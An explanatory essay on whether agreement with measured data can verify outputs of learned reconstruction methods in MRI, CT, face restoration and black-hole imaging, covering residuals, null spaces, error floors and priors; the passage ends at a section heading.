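# Whether Agreement with Observed Data Can Verify the Outputs of Learned AI Systems

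## What does it mean for an output to agree with the data?

An inverse problem is the task of working back from measurements to the object that produced them. When a hospital scans a knee, the scanner records radio signals or X-ray intensities, and a computer then looks for an image that would account for them. Astronomers, geophysicists and operators of imaging satellites face the same task with other instruments. For decades mathematicians designed the procedures by hand. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to do this, typically on many pairs of measurements and good images. The results often look better than those of the older methods, but they can contain hallucinations, which are realistic-looking features that the real object does not have.

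One way to check such an output is to calculate the measurements a scanner would have recorded from an object like the one in the network's image, and compare them with the measurements it did record. If the two differ by more than noise can explain, something is wrong. If they agree, the conclusion is less obvious and depends on some definitions.

### The forward model

Most of the literature starts from one equation:

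y = Ax + e

Here x is the object (for an image, the list of its pixel values), y is the list of measurements and e is the noise. A is the forward model, the rule that gives the measurements a given object would produce. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes the equation as a numerical model of the imaging device. Anyone who knows x can calculate Ax directly. The inverse problem is to get from y back to x. A method's estimate of x, written x̂, is called a reconstruction.

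Suppose, for example, that an image has only two pixels, with unknown values a and b, and the instrument takes a single measurement of a + 2b. The reading is 10, with noise of at most 0.5 in either direction. Then x is the pair (a, b), y is 10, and A is the operation that adds the first pixel to twice the second.

Real forward models are larger but of the same kind. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet to magnetise atomic nuclei in the body, mostly those of hydrogen, and a radio pulse to tip the magnetisation sideways. As *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) explains, the tipped magnetisation gives off a signal that receiver coils pick up, while additional magnetic fields that vary across the body shift the signal's phase by an amount that depends on position. Each reading is therefore one value of the Fourier transform of the magnetisation,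 which measures how much of one wave pattern, with its own spacing and direction, the image contains. The grid of these readings is called k-space, and once the scanner has filled it, an inverse Fourier transform turns it into an image. The forward model for MRI therefore multiplies the image by the sensitivity of each coil, takes the Fourier transform, and keeps the points of k-space that the scanner sampled.

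Filling the grid takes time, and long scans limit how many patients a hospital can see and make it more likely that a patient will move and spoil the image. Hospitals can shorten the scan by skipping part of k-space. With an acceleration factor of R, the scanner collects 1/R of the points, so at R = 4 three quarters of the grid stays empty. *MosaicMRI* (2026), a paper on a dataset of raw musculoskeletal scans, points out that perfect recovery is then generally impossible without further assumptions about the image. Some changes to the image, which together make up the null space of A, have no effect on the remaining measurements.

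X-ray computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through an object from many directions and records how much of each ray gets through. *The LoDoPaB-CT Dataset* (2019) bases its account of CT on the Beer–Lambert law, under which the logarithm of the ratio of the intensity at the source to that at the detector gives the total attenuation along the ray. Each measurement is thus a sum over the pixels that one ray crosses. Kiss, Biguri and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Learned Algorithms for Computed Tomography Image Reconstruction Tasks*, write A as a matrix with one row for each ray. A ray that ran twice as far through the second pixel as through the first would give the toy measurement a + 2b.

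The reason to measure less in CT is to limit radiation. More viewing angles raise the dose and with it the potential risk of cancer, according to *Physics-Guided Null-Space Diffusion with Sparse Masking for Corrective Sparse-View CT Reconstruction* (2025). Kiss and colleagues tested learned methods on the usual kinds of reduced scan. Sparse-angle scans measure from fewer directions, limited-angle scans cover only part of the circle, and low-dose scans use a weaker beam, which makes every reading noisier.

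### The residual and the noise level

The residual, y − Ax̂, is the difference between the actual measurements and those that the forward model predicts from the output. An output is data-consistent if its residual is no larger than the noise allows.

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, give a formal version that also covers forward models more complicated than a matrix. They write the measurement as y = f(x) + e, where f is any continuous rule and e can be any error smaller than a fixed size ε. A reconstruction x̂ is consistent with y if

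‖f(x̂) − y‖ < ε

where the double bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers. In other words, what is left over must itself be a possible piece of noise. Some systems return many different images for one scan, and the definition then requires every one of them to pass. Iagaru and colleagues also distinguish a consistent output from a consistent method. A method earns the name only if its outputs pass for every measurement that the instrument could deliver, so a run of good residuals on test scans does not establish it.

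Suppose a system returns (2, 3) for the toy image. The forward model predicts 2 + 6 = 8, so the residual is 2. This exceeds the largest possible noise, 0.5, so the check rejects the output. If the system returns (2, 4) instead, the prediction is 10, the residual is zero, and the output passes.

Dittmer and Maass (2019), in *A Projectional Ansatz to Reconstruction*, pose the same test by asking whether a reconstruction could have created the measurement, given the noise level. When an instrument takes many thousands of readings, random errors of a known typical size add up to nearly the same total, δ, every time. The true object then leaves a residual of about δ and hardly ever one near zero, so an output with a much smaller residual has reproduced the noise along with the signal. Dittmer and Maass therefore count an output as valid when its residual equals δ, although in practice they often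 use the simpler condition that it be at most δ.

They also compared the two approaches on a simulated CT scan with 30 viewing angles and 1% noise. They fitted an untrained neural network to the measurements, once pushing the residual towards zero and once steering it towards δ. Over 120 hours of computing, the second version's images deteriorated much less and, apart from short spikes, scored better on every quality measure. One synthetic test image is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that the output with the smallest residual need not be the best one.

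Choosing the threshold also takes some judgement. Noise in MRI is Gaussian, so it has no strict upper limit, and a tight threshold will sometimes reject the true object. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (Haltmeier and Hwang, 2026) uses a looser condition called near data consistency, in which the residual may reach some constant multiple of the noise bound. With a larger multiple, the check accepts more outputs, both correct and incorrect.

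### Three uses of the same comparison

Iagaru and colleagues describe how several fields use the comparison for different purposes. The first is to test a finished output by computing the residual, then accepting or rejecting the output. Specialists in satellite imaging do this when they merge a sharp greyscale image with a coarser colour one, and the idea also appears in medical imaging.

The second use comes earlier, while a method is still searching for its output or a network is still in training. Heckel and colleagues give the standard objective for the search as

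‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

and the method looks for the image x that makes the total smallest. The first term is the squared residual. R(x) is a penalty that is large for undesirable images, and the number λ sets how much the penalty counts. For Gaussian noise the first term has a statistical meaning, since making it small amounts to choosing an image under which the actual measurements were probable. But a term in a sum is only an incentive. If λ is large, the best total can belong to an image whose residual is well above the noise, so an output from such a search still has to go through the test.

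Third, engineers can build agreement with the data into the system itself. Many of the best-performing MRI networks alternate between a block that adjusts the image to match the measurements more closely and a block that removes noise and artefacts. Some designs also guarantee that the final output passes the agreement check.

A large practical advantage of the after-the-fact test is that it needs no ground truth, meaning the real object or a reference good enough to stand in for it. It needs only the measurements, the forward model and an estimate of the noise, so a hospital could compute the residual for every patient on the day of the scan from data it already holds. References are hard to get in medicine because a patient who has had a fast scan has usually not had a slow one for comparison, and repeating a CT scan means repeating the radiation. Kiss and colleagues avoided this problem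 by using a laboratory dataset of objects that imitate tissue, with reference scans taken at high dose and from more angles than necessary. They note that defining a ground truth in CT usually involves some choice or trade-off, and they treat the images reconstructed from these cleaner scans as the ground truth for their tests.

### Not refuted, supported, verified

When people report that an output agrees with the data, they may mean that the data do not refute it, that the data support it, or that the data verify it. Passing a check against the data establishes by itself only the first of these claims, which is the weakest.

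If the output and the forward model are both right and the noise stays within its bound, the residual will be small. A large residual therefore refutes at least one of these assumptions, but doesn't show which. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) make this point about computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. Philosophers call the extra assumptions behind a prediction auxiliary hypotheses, and any of them may be the false one. In MRI, for example, the patient may have moved, the scanner's path through k-space may have contained an error, or the magnetic field may have been uneven. Heckel and colleagues list all three as cases where the forward model is not fully known.

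Such faults can make the check reject a correct output or accept a wrong one. Suppose the toy instrument really measures a + 3b and nobody has noticed. The true pixels, (4, 2), produce the reading of 10, but the assumed rule predicts 8 from them, so the check rejects the correct answer. It still accepts (2, 4), for which the real instrument would have recorded 14. Oreskes and colleagues warn that errors in different assumptions can cancel in this way, and that there is often no way to know when they have.

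Agreement with the data does not verify an output, even when the forward model is perfect. Oreskes and colleagues, citing the Latin *verus* ("true"), use "verify" to mean establishing that a claim is true. Inferring that a claim is true because its prediction succeeded is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In their example, a writer promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds her at her desk cannot conclude that it is raining, because she may have chosen to work on a fine day. Likewise, (2, 4) and (6, 2) both predict a reading of 10, but at most one of them is the real image.

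Oreskes and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, and they suspect the same is true of many artificial intelligence models. That suspicion may be too hasty for image reconstruction. They accept that verification is possible in a closed system, where every component has been independently established and is known to be correct. An aquifer is far from meeting this condition. A calibrated scanner comes closer, but one would also have to know something about which objects could have been in it.

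Papers differ on whether agreement with data can even support an output. The philosopher Karl Popper held that observations can only eliminate hypotheses. *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration* (2025) applies this view to models of what lies underground, arguing that field data should be used to reject models and never to confirm them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says Popper was wrong, since evidence commonly raises or lowers rational confidence without settling the matter. *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?* (2009) also argues that observations rule in hypotheses as much as they rule them out.

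The toy case favours the second camp, at least when the possibilities are known. Let each pixel be a whole number from 0 to 9, with all 100 pairs equally likely beforehand. Only five pairs give a reading of 10 within the noise: (0, 5), (2, 4), (4, 3), (6, 2) and (8, 1). The measurement therefore supports the output (2, 4) by raising its probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, but the output is still more likely wrong than right. How much support it gives also depends on the list of possibilities, which did not come from the measurement. If the pixels can take fractional values, many more pairs agree with the reading and each one is less probable.

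Haltmeier and Hwang similarly distinguish two kinds of hallucination. In the first, the added feature pushes the predicted measurements outside the range the noise allows. They call this unacceptable because it contradicts the only information the measurements provide. In the second, the feature fits the data, but the data alone do not justify it. They regard this kind as unavoidable to some extent. The residual can reveal only the first kind. For example, if the true pixels are (6, 2), a system that returns (2, 4) gets both values wrong but has a residual of zero.

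## Why can very different outputs fit the same data?

Suppose an instrument records only the sum a + 2b for a two-pixel image (a, b). The images (2, 4) and (6, 2) are very different, but both give a reading of 10. Going from the first to the second raises a by 4, which adds 4 to the sum, and lowers b by 2, which subtracts 4. The reading therefore cannot show which image produced it.

### Changes that leave the measurements as they were

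The same cancellation happens for every multiple of the change (2, −1). For any number t,

(a + 2t) + 2(b − t) = a + 2b

These multiples form the null space of the toy instrument. When the forward model is a matrix A, a change v belongs to the null space if Av = 0. Since A(x + v) = Ax + Av = Ax, adding v to an image changes neither the predicted measurements nor the residual. A system that returns an output with a good residual could therefore have returned infinitely many others with the same residual.

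Each measurement can remove at most one degree of freedom, so with n pixels and m measurements, the null space has at least n − m dimensions. These are independent directions in which the image can change without changing the measurements. The toy instrument has two pixels and one measurement, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1 such direction.

In MRI, each point of k-space corresponds to one wave pattern, so adding a pattern to the image changes only that point. If the scanner skipped the point, the pattern is a free direction, because it can be present at any strength without affecting the data. A slice of 320 by 256 pixels has 81,920 such points, and a scan with an acceleration factor of 5 skips about 65,500 of them. Scanners usually measure the centre of k-space, which holds the coarse patterns, and skip points further out, so most of the free directions concern fine detail. Using several receiver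 coils reduces this freedom, because each coil records a differently weighted version of the image, and some of the free directions become weakly measured.

### Changes that the noise hides

An instrument with no null space can still leave the image almost as uncertain. Suppose the toy instrument takes a second reading, of a + 2.1b. Two equations for two unknowns now have exactly one solution, so any change to the image changes at least one reading. If the true image is (6, 2), the noiseless readings are 10 and 10.2. Now suppose noise lowers the second reading by 0.2, well within the limit of 0.5, so that both readings are 10. The only image that fits them exactly is (10, 0), which has a residual of zero even though both of its pixels are wrong.

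Singular values measure how serious this is. Any matrix A has a set of perpendicular directions in the space of images, each with a singular value. The singular value is how far the predicted measurements move when the image moves one unit in that direction. Directions with a value of zero belong to the null space. For the two-reading instrument, the values are about 3.2 and 0.03. The image has to move about 16 units along the weaker direction, which is close to (2, −1), to change the readings by 0.5 in total.

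The noise determines which differences in the measurements are too small to detect. If noise can shift the measurements by up to ε, two objects can produce the same data whenever their noiseless measurements are less than 2ε apart, because noise can shift each set of measurements towards the other. A better detector lowers ε and so makes more of the image recoverable, but the part of the image in the null space remains unrecoverable.

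Most of these hidden changes would make the image look obviously wrong. For example, adding a single unsampled wave pattern to a picture of a knee produces stripes, which a radiologist would recognise as an artefact. Jin, Li and Li (2026), in *Measurement Geometry and Design for Trustworthy Generative Inverse Problems*, therefore consider only the directions that lead from one realistic image to another nearby. They call the smallest singular value over these directions α. If the output is a realistic image close to the true one, and some further conditions hold, its error is at most 2‖e‖/α, where ‖e‖ is the size of the noise. Halving α therefore doubles this bound.

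Jin and colleagues illustrated the danger with handwritten digits. They used a generative network, which is trained to produce new images resembling its training examples, to complete a digit from a few of its pixel rows. The network completed many digits correctly, but it also turned a 9 into a plausible 7. The two digits differ mainly in the strokes that close the loop of the 9, so rows that miss those strokes fit both. The researchers kept the network, the search procedure and the number of rows fixed and changed only which rows the network received. For the same digit, some choices of rows led to severe hallucinations and others did not.

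### How wrong must an answer be?

The feasible set contains every object that is considered possible and fits the measurements. If the pixels of the toy image cannot be negative and the reading of 10 is exact, the feasible set is the line segment from (10, 0) to (0, 5). By Pythagoras, its ends are √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2 apart.

That distance limits every possible method. Let x₁ and x₂ be two possible objects that give the same data y. The method receives only y, so it has to return the same answer z whichever of the two is real. A detour through z cannot be shorter than the direct route:

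‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖x₁ − z‖ + ‖z − x₂‖

The two terms on the right are the errors of z for the two objects. Their sum is at least 11.2, so at least one of the errors must be 5.6 or more, which is half the distance between the objects. The bound also applies to a system that draws its answers at random, because it is as likely to draw a given answer for x₁ as for x₂. More training can change z but not x₁ or x₂, so the bound still holds.

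The midpoint, (5, 2.5), limits the worst error to 5.6. A system that returns (10, 0) also passes the check, but its error could be as large as 11.2.

Changing the assumptions or the reading changes the result:

| Images considered possible | Reading | Furthest pair | Distance | Worst error is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative pixels | exactly 10 | (10, 0) and (0, 5) | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Non-negative pixels | 10, noise up to 0.5 | (10.5, 0) and (0, 5.25) | 11.7 | 5.9 |
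| Whole numbers from 0 to 9 | 10, noise up to 0.5 | (8, 1) and (0, 5) | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Non-negative pixels | exactly 2 | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The third row shows how much the unavoidable error depends on assumptions about the object. Restricting the pixels to whole numbers reduces the error even though the instrument is the same. The last row has the same instrument and assumption as the first, but with a reading of 2, the images that fit can differ much less. This is mainly because the pixels cannot be negative, and few non-negative images are dark enough to fit.

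### From one measurement to a whole problem

The worst-case kernel size extends this idea to every measurement an instrument could record. Iagaru and colleagues define it as the largest distance between any two possible objects that can produce the same data ("kernel" is another word for null space). No method can have a worst-case error smaller than half this distance. If each toy pixel can lie anywhere between 0 and 10 and the readings are exact, the worst-case kernel size is 11.2, which occurs at every reading from 10 to 20. At a reading of 0, the only possible image is (0, 0).

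A single measurement can determine the worst-case error, so the worst case may be a poor guide to ordinary performance. Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2026), in *Average Kernel Sizes*, use an average instead. For each of a number of measurements, they collect many objects that could have produced it and take the distances between all pairs of these objects. The average kernel size is the average of these distances over all the measurements. Any method's average error on the collected objects is at least half the average kernel size. For a plain average, this follows from the same detour argument. The distance between two objects that could have produced the same measurement is at most the error of the method's output z for one plus its error for the other, so the average distance over all pairs is at most twice the average error.

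The five whole-number images that fit a reading of 10 are 4.5 apart on average, so any single answer must miss by at least half that, about 2.2, on average. The best single answer is the middle image, (4, 3), which misses by 2.7 on average.

Gottschling and colleagues computed the floor for a microscope that locates single glowing molecules from a small grid of light intensities. They used four set-ups, from a bright molecule on a dark background to a faint one on a bright background. Each set-up had 25 measurements, and for each measurement they generated 1,501 combinations of position and brightness that could have produced it. The floors were 1.9, 2.8, 4.5 and 8.2 nanometres. The best estimators, the mean and the median of the possible positions, had errors of about 2.6, 4.0, 6.3 and 11.6 nanometres.

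Despite that gap, no method can do better than the mean on these examples, because the mean has the smallest possible root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error). Algebraically, its error is about 0.71 times the average kernel size, a little above the guaranteed half. The reported figures match this ratio closely.

Their second test was on satellite images enlarged fourfold from coarser versions. The floor for the error was 145 in the units of the data. Simple interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from its neighbours, had an error of 161, and a modern generative network had an error of 184. By this measure, the network's images were further from the real scenes than the interpolated ones, though they may look sharper. Both methods were fairly near the floor, so even a much better network could reduce the error only by a limited amount.

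To obtain the pairs of images for this second floor with little effort, Gottschling and colleagues took each real image, reversed the sign of its null-space part and treated the result as another possible scene. The floor holds only if these reversed images are realistic. In the toy example, the procedure turns (4, 3) into (0, 5), which is allowed, but it turns (6, 2) into (−2, 6), which fits the reading but is not allowed because it has a negative pixel. For the satellite data, the evidence that the reversed images are realistic is a visual comparison. The microscope result similarly depends on how well the 1,501 samples represent the real possibilities.

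Even so, one can compute such a lower bound on error before training any network. Gottschling and colleagues note that the leading methods on many benchmarks have reached very similar errors, and they ask whether the data and the instrument set that bound. If so, a new method that uses the same measurements cannot do much better on average, however good its images look.

### Many outputs for one measurement

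Nobody can list the feasible set for real images, but a generative network can produce examples from it. In a 2019 conference abstract, *Exploring the Hallucination Risk of Deep Generative Models in MR Image Recovery*, Edupuganti, Mardani and colleagues trained such a network on knee scans from 19 patients. For each test image, they drew 1,000 outputs and corrected each to agree with the k-space points the scanner had sampled. All 1,000 fit those points equally well, so the residual could not be used to choose among them.

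The outputs still differed from one another. They varied more when the scanner skipped more of k-space (a factor of 5 rather than 2). They also varied more when training put more weight on realism, which was enforced by a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones. Edupuganti and colleagues say the risk is greatest in fine detail, as one would expect with the outer part of k-space missing. They consider major hallucinations quite unlikely with moderate settings.

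That reassurance depends on the network, which was trained on 19 knees. The 1,000 images show which outputs it is likely to produce. If an unusual injury is missing from its training data, the network may never produce an image of it, even though such an image would fit the scan just as well. A wide spread of outputs proves that the data allow different answers, but such answers may also exist when the spread is narrow.

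The same ambiguity is easier to see in faces. PULSE, a system released by Duke University in 2020, turned tiny, blurred portraits into sharp ones. It searched the faces a generative network could produce for one that matched the blurred input when shrunk to the same size. Shrinking an image roughly replaces each block of pixels with its average. With 8-by-8-pixel blocks, each average puts only one constraint on 64 pixel values, leaving 63 free to vary. A face from PULSE therefore matched its input by design but could still be a different person's.

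A photograph of a masked person is a more extreme case. The forward model deletes the pixels behind the mask, so everything there lies in the null space. Any mouth and chin give a residual of zero, provided the visible pixels stay the same.

In January 2026, a masked US Immigration and Customs Enforcement agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Social media users asked the chatbot Grok to remove the agent's mask and ran the result through a reverse image search. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) reports that this led people to name Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who had nothing to do with the shooting. In CP24's *AI enhanced images fuel confusion, false accusations after Minneapolis shootings* (2026), an expert explained that the tool could not determine what the man's face looked like and filled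 the gap from pictures of other people.

Cooper and Farid then measured how well such tools work. They removed the lower half of 400 portraits, asked commercial systems to restore the faces and compared the results with the originals using face-recognition software. On the software's scale from −1 to 1, two photographs of the same person averaged 0.71 and photographs of two different people averaged 0.04. The restored faces averaged 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.52 for Gemini and 0.51 for Grok, which restored only 80 of the portraits. The restored faces scored higher than a stranger's would, no doubt partly because the original eyes and forehead were still in the picture, but well below a real second photograph of the same person.

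The researchers also used real photographs of 91 US senators in medical masks. They set the recognition software to confuse two strangers only once in a million comparisons. At that setting, it failed to match 45% to 52% of the unmasked faces to the right senator, depending on the program. When they asked ChatGPT to unmask one senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, so the same request produced noticeably different faces. A real mask reveals a little more than a deleted half, since its shape follows the face beneath. The failures are also more significant because photographs of these senators may have been in the tools' training data.

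Blurring, unlike masking, often weakens fine detail without removing it, so some of the detail can be recovered when there is little noise. When the recording is also noisy or has few pixels, the tool has to invent the rest. In *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* (2026), anlen and Ivens recall that human rights trainers used to mock television detectives who brought a blurred face into focus with a few clicks. The trainers' rule was that nobody can enhance what isn't there, which is right for hidden pixels but too strict for blur.

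After federal agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in a second Minneapolis shooting that month, an AI-sharpened frame from a blurry video spread widely. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that the general shapes mostly matched the footage, but one agent had no head and a boot had become something like a piece of rock. *'Misrepresent reality'* (Goldhamer and Chopra, 2026) reports that the image led some users to claim that Pretti had a weapon in his right hand. The verified footage showed a phone. Blurring the sharpened image again might well have exposed an error as large as a missing head. A small object in a hand could be much harder to catch this way, because at low resolution a phone and a gun may cover nearly the same few pixels.

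### Underdetermination in science

Philosophers call a more general form of this problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Kyle Stanford's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces it with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. This is the equation a + 2b = 10 again, and the total rules out six oranges but leaves several combinations open.

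The physicist Pierre Duhem raised two separate difficulties in the early twentieth century. One is the problem of auxiliary hypotheses, which also makes a large residual hard to interpret. The other is that evidence that fits one theory may fit others as well. Duhem observed that ruling out one account of light would not prove its rival, because light might be something nobody had yet thought of. W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. He held that experience constrains our beliefs only as a whole and leaves us much freedom in choosing which to revise.

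Many philosophers remain unimpressed by the mere possibility of rival theories. Philip Kitcher's reply was "give us a rival explanation", so that we can judge whether it is serious enough to threaten confidence in the accepted theory. Good examples are hard to find in most sciences. Rival images are easy to produce, because any output that fits the data will still fit after adding a change from the null space. The result may be a knee covered in stripes, which is not a serious rival. However, the 7 that fits the data from a 9 is a serious rival, as are the many faces that fit behind one mask.

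Stanford worries about serious theories that scientists have so far failed to conceive. This worry applies less to images, because every possible image of a given size is a list of pixel values, so the full range of candidates is known in advance even if nobody could look through them all. But scientists may still have failed to conceive of a fault in the forward model.

The ambiguity also depends on the instrument. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories with the same observable consequences today may not stay that way, because new instruments change what scientists can observe. In the toy example, a second reading of a + b = 8, if exact, leaves (6, 2) as the only image that fits. In some philosophical examples, the ambiguity is permanent. Under Newton's physics, no observation could reveal whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed. By contrast,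 a slower MRI scan would fill the gaps left by a fast one. In practice, though, it may be impossible to collect more data because the patient has gone home or, with video of a shooting, because the event is over.

Laudan and Leplin also objected that two theories with identical predictions need not be equally well supported, because one may follow from a broader theory that has good evidence of its own. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) likewise attributes the thesis to too simple an account of how evidence supports a theory. For images, the corresponding evidence comes from outside the scan. Thousands of earlier knee scans can make one image far more credible than another with the same residual. A reconstruction method uses such knowledge, as a prior or regularisation, to choose between them.

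## How do priors and regularisation choose among the outputs that fit?

When many images fit a measurement equally well, a method that returns only one of them must select it by some other criterion. Engineers write this criterion either as a penalty on undesirable images or as a probability for every image, and the two are equivalent for many purposes.

### Penalties and probabilities

The penalty approach, which mathematicians call the variational form, minimises the squared residual plus a weighted penalty, ‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x). A traditional choice for R is the energy of the image, meaning the sum of its squared pixel values. For the two-pixel instrument that measures a + 2b and reads 10, the quantity to minimise is

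(a + 2b − 10)² + λ(a² + b²)

The Bayesian approach begins with a prior, p(x), which is the probability of each image before anyone has seen the measurements. It also needs the likelihood, p(y | x), which is the probability of obtaining the measurements y if x is the real object. Bayes's rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each image once the measurements are in:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

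where ∝ means "is proportional to". An image can have a high likelihood and still be improbable. A knee covered in stripes may fit a fast MRI scan perfectly, but its prior probability is close to zero, and so is its posterior probability.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and shows how the two approaches correspond. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then −log p(y | x) equals ‖Ax − y‖²/2σ² plus a constant. If each pixel has a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation s, then −log p(x) equals (a² + b²)/2s² plus a constant. Adding the two and multiplying by 2σ² gives the energy objective above, with

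λ = σ²/s²

The image with the smallest total is therefore the one with the highest posterior probability. The formula also implies that the weight should quadruple if the noise doubles, because noisier data should count for less relative to the prior.

Other penalties correspond to other priors. For example, penalising the sum of the absolute pixel values corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at zero, and the most probable image often has many pixels that are exactly zero. Engineers often pick a penalty because it works well and tune λ by trial, so they need not believe the matching prior. Finding the most probable image also doesn't show how probable the alternatives are.

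### How much weight the penalty should have

For the toy instrument, the energy objective has its minimum at a = 10/(5 + λ) and b = 20/(5 + λ). With λ = 5, the output is (1, 2). The forward model predicts a reading of 5 from this image, which misses the actual reading by ten times the largest possible noise because the penalty is too strong. The output passes the check only if λ is below about 0.26.

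A very small penalty weight is dangerous when the instrument measures some direction weakly, as it does when the second reading is a + 2.1b. Noise of only 0.2 in that reading moved the exact fit from the true image, (6, 2), to (10, 0), which is 4.5 away. A fit with almost no penalty shifts in the same way.

With λ = 0.1, the output is about (1.96, 3.92) for the noiseless readings and (1.98, 3.86) for the noisy ones, so the noise now moves it by only 0.06. Both outputs pass the check, but both are about 4.5 from the true image. The penalty makes the output stable by determining its component along the weakly measured direction, and here that component is wrong.

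A common rule is to raise the regularisation weight until the residual reaches the noise level. Dittmer and Maass set the same target for a valid reconstruction. This prevents the method from fitting noise or ignoring data, but it doesn't show whether the regulariser's preference was a good one.

### Three preferences, three images

Now suppose the single reading of 10 is exact, so that every candidate satisfies a + 2b = 10. A method that minimises energy returns (2, 4), the point on this line closest to (0, 0). Its energy is 4 + 16 = 20, compared with 40 for (6, 2).

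A method that minimises the sum of absolute values among the outputs that fit returns (0, 5). The sum is 5 there, 6 at (2, 4) and 8 at (6, 2). Minimising this sum is the standard way to look for sparse images, in which most pixels are zero.

A third method learns its prior from earlier images. Suppose those images average (6, 2), and the two pixels vary independently and by the same amount around their averages. Under a Gaussian prior centred on (6, 2), images closer to that point are more probable. Since (6, 2) itself fits the reading, the method returns it.

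| Preference | Output | Residual | Error if the truth is (8, 1) | Error if the truth is (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least energy | (2, 4) | 0 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Least sum of absolute values | (0, 5) | 0 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Learned prior centred on (6, 2) | (6, 2) | 0 | 2.2 | 6.7 |

If the true image is (8, 1), the learned prior does much better than the other two. If it is (0, 5), the learned prior does worst and the sparse method is exactly right. Under suitable conditions, the sparse method is guaranteed to recover the image exactly if the image is sparse. The residual is zero in every row, so it cannot be used to rank the outputs in either case.

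### Where the data have no say

The Bayesian formula shows why collecting the reading more precisely would not help. Two images with the same predicted measurements have the same likelihood, which cancels when one divides their posterior probabilities:

p(x₁ | y) / p(x₂ | y) = p(x₁) / p(x₂)

If (6, 2) was three times as probable as (2, 4) before the reading of 10, it is still three times as probable afterwards, whichever image is real.

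The same reasoning applies to whole images. Any image x is the sum of a measured part m and a part n that lies in the null space. In the toy example, m points along (1, 2) and n along (2, −1). Since An = 0, the likelihood depends only on m, and Bayes's rule becomes

p(m, n | y) ∝ p(y | m) × p(m) × p(n | m)

The measurements y appear only in the first factor, which does not contain n. Therefore

p(n | m, y) = p(n | m)

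Once the measured part is fixed, the posterior along the null space is exactly what the prior said it would be.

Measurements can influence the null-space part indirectly if the prior links it to the measured part. Suppose the two pixels were equal in every training image. A single reading of 10 would then imply the whole image, (3.33, 3.33). Learned methods for MRI use such links, since the coarse shape of a knee makes some fine details much more likely than others. But the links are learned from earlier knees. If an injury means that one doesn't hold for a new patient, and the difference lies in the null space, the scan contains nothing that could correct the error.

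### Priors that networks learn

A network can learn a preference from examples in several ways. Researchers may train it to give low scores to good images and high scores to damaged ones, then use the score as the penalty R(x). Other methods have no explicit penalty. In the MRI networks that alternate between fitting the data and removing noise, for example, the prior is whatever the network has learned to treat as noise.

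Generative networks allow a stricter approach. PULSE, for example, searched only the faces its network could produce, which amounts to giving every other face a prior probability of zero.

Many recent methods use diffusion models. Training adds noise to example images in small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the process. To do so, it must learn the "score", the direction of change that most quickly makes a noisy image more probable. A reconstruction method can follow the score towards realistic images while a second term pulls the result towards the measurements.

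Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024), in *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors*, point out that such shortcuts typically do not produce the exact posterior. To approximate it more closely, they used the diffusion model to calculate a lower bound on the probability of any proposed image. They then trained a second network to generate images that scored well on both this bound and the likelihood. Choosing a prior was unusually hard in their case because nobody had ever seen M87\*.

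### The black hole M87*

M87* is the supermassive black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, about 55 million light years away. In April 2017, seven of the eight radio telescopes in the Event Horizon Telescope, a network spanning six locations, observed it on four days. Each pair of telescopes measures one value of the Fourier transform of the sky at a time, so the data resemble an MRI scan with most of k-space missing.

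Seven telescopes form only 21 pairs, and pairs that stand close together record no fine detail. The Earth's rotation adds measurements by changing each pair's position relative to the source, so that each pair traces a curve through the Fourier grid, but the gaps between the curves stay empty. The atmosphere and the instruments also add errors to the recorded values.

*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (Akiyama, Alberdi and colleagues, 2019) describes how the collaboration turned these data into the famous orange ring. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, by the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2024), reconstructs the process and the reasoning behind it.

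Four teams first made images separately. Two mainly used CLEAN, the traditional method in radio astronomy, which assumes that the sky consists of separate points of light. CLEAN starts from the flawed image produced by leaving the gaps empty, finds the brightest point, subtracts the pattern that the telescopes would record from such a point, and repeats. The other two teams mainly used the variational form. All four obtained a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, brightest in the south, but their images differed in the ring's thickness and in how the brightness varied around it.

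The collaboration then chose the settings more systematically. It simulated what the telescopes would have recorded from four known shapes: a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs. Three software packages reconstructed these shapes with many combinations of settings, and the collaboration kept the combinations that came close to the originals. It kept 1,572 of 37,500 combinations for the eht-imaging package, and 529 of 10,800 and 30 of 1,008 for the other two.

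Several of these settings were weights on penalties. Different penalties favoured smooth images, patches with sharp edges, images with few bright pixels, and a resemblance to a round blob. The collaboration applied the best combination for each package to the real data, blurred the three results to the same resolution and averaged them.

### The same data under four learned priors

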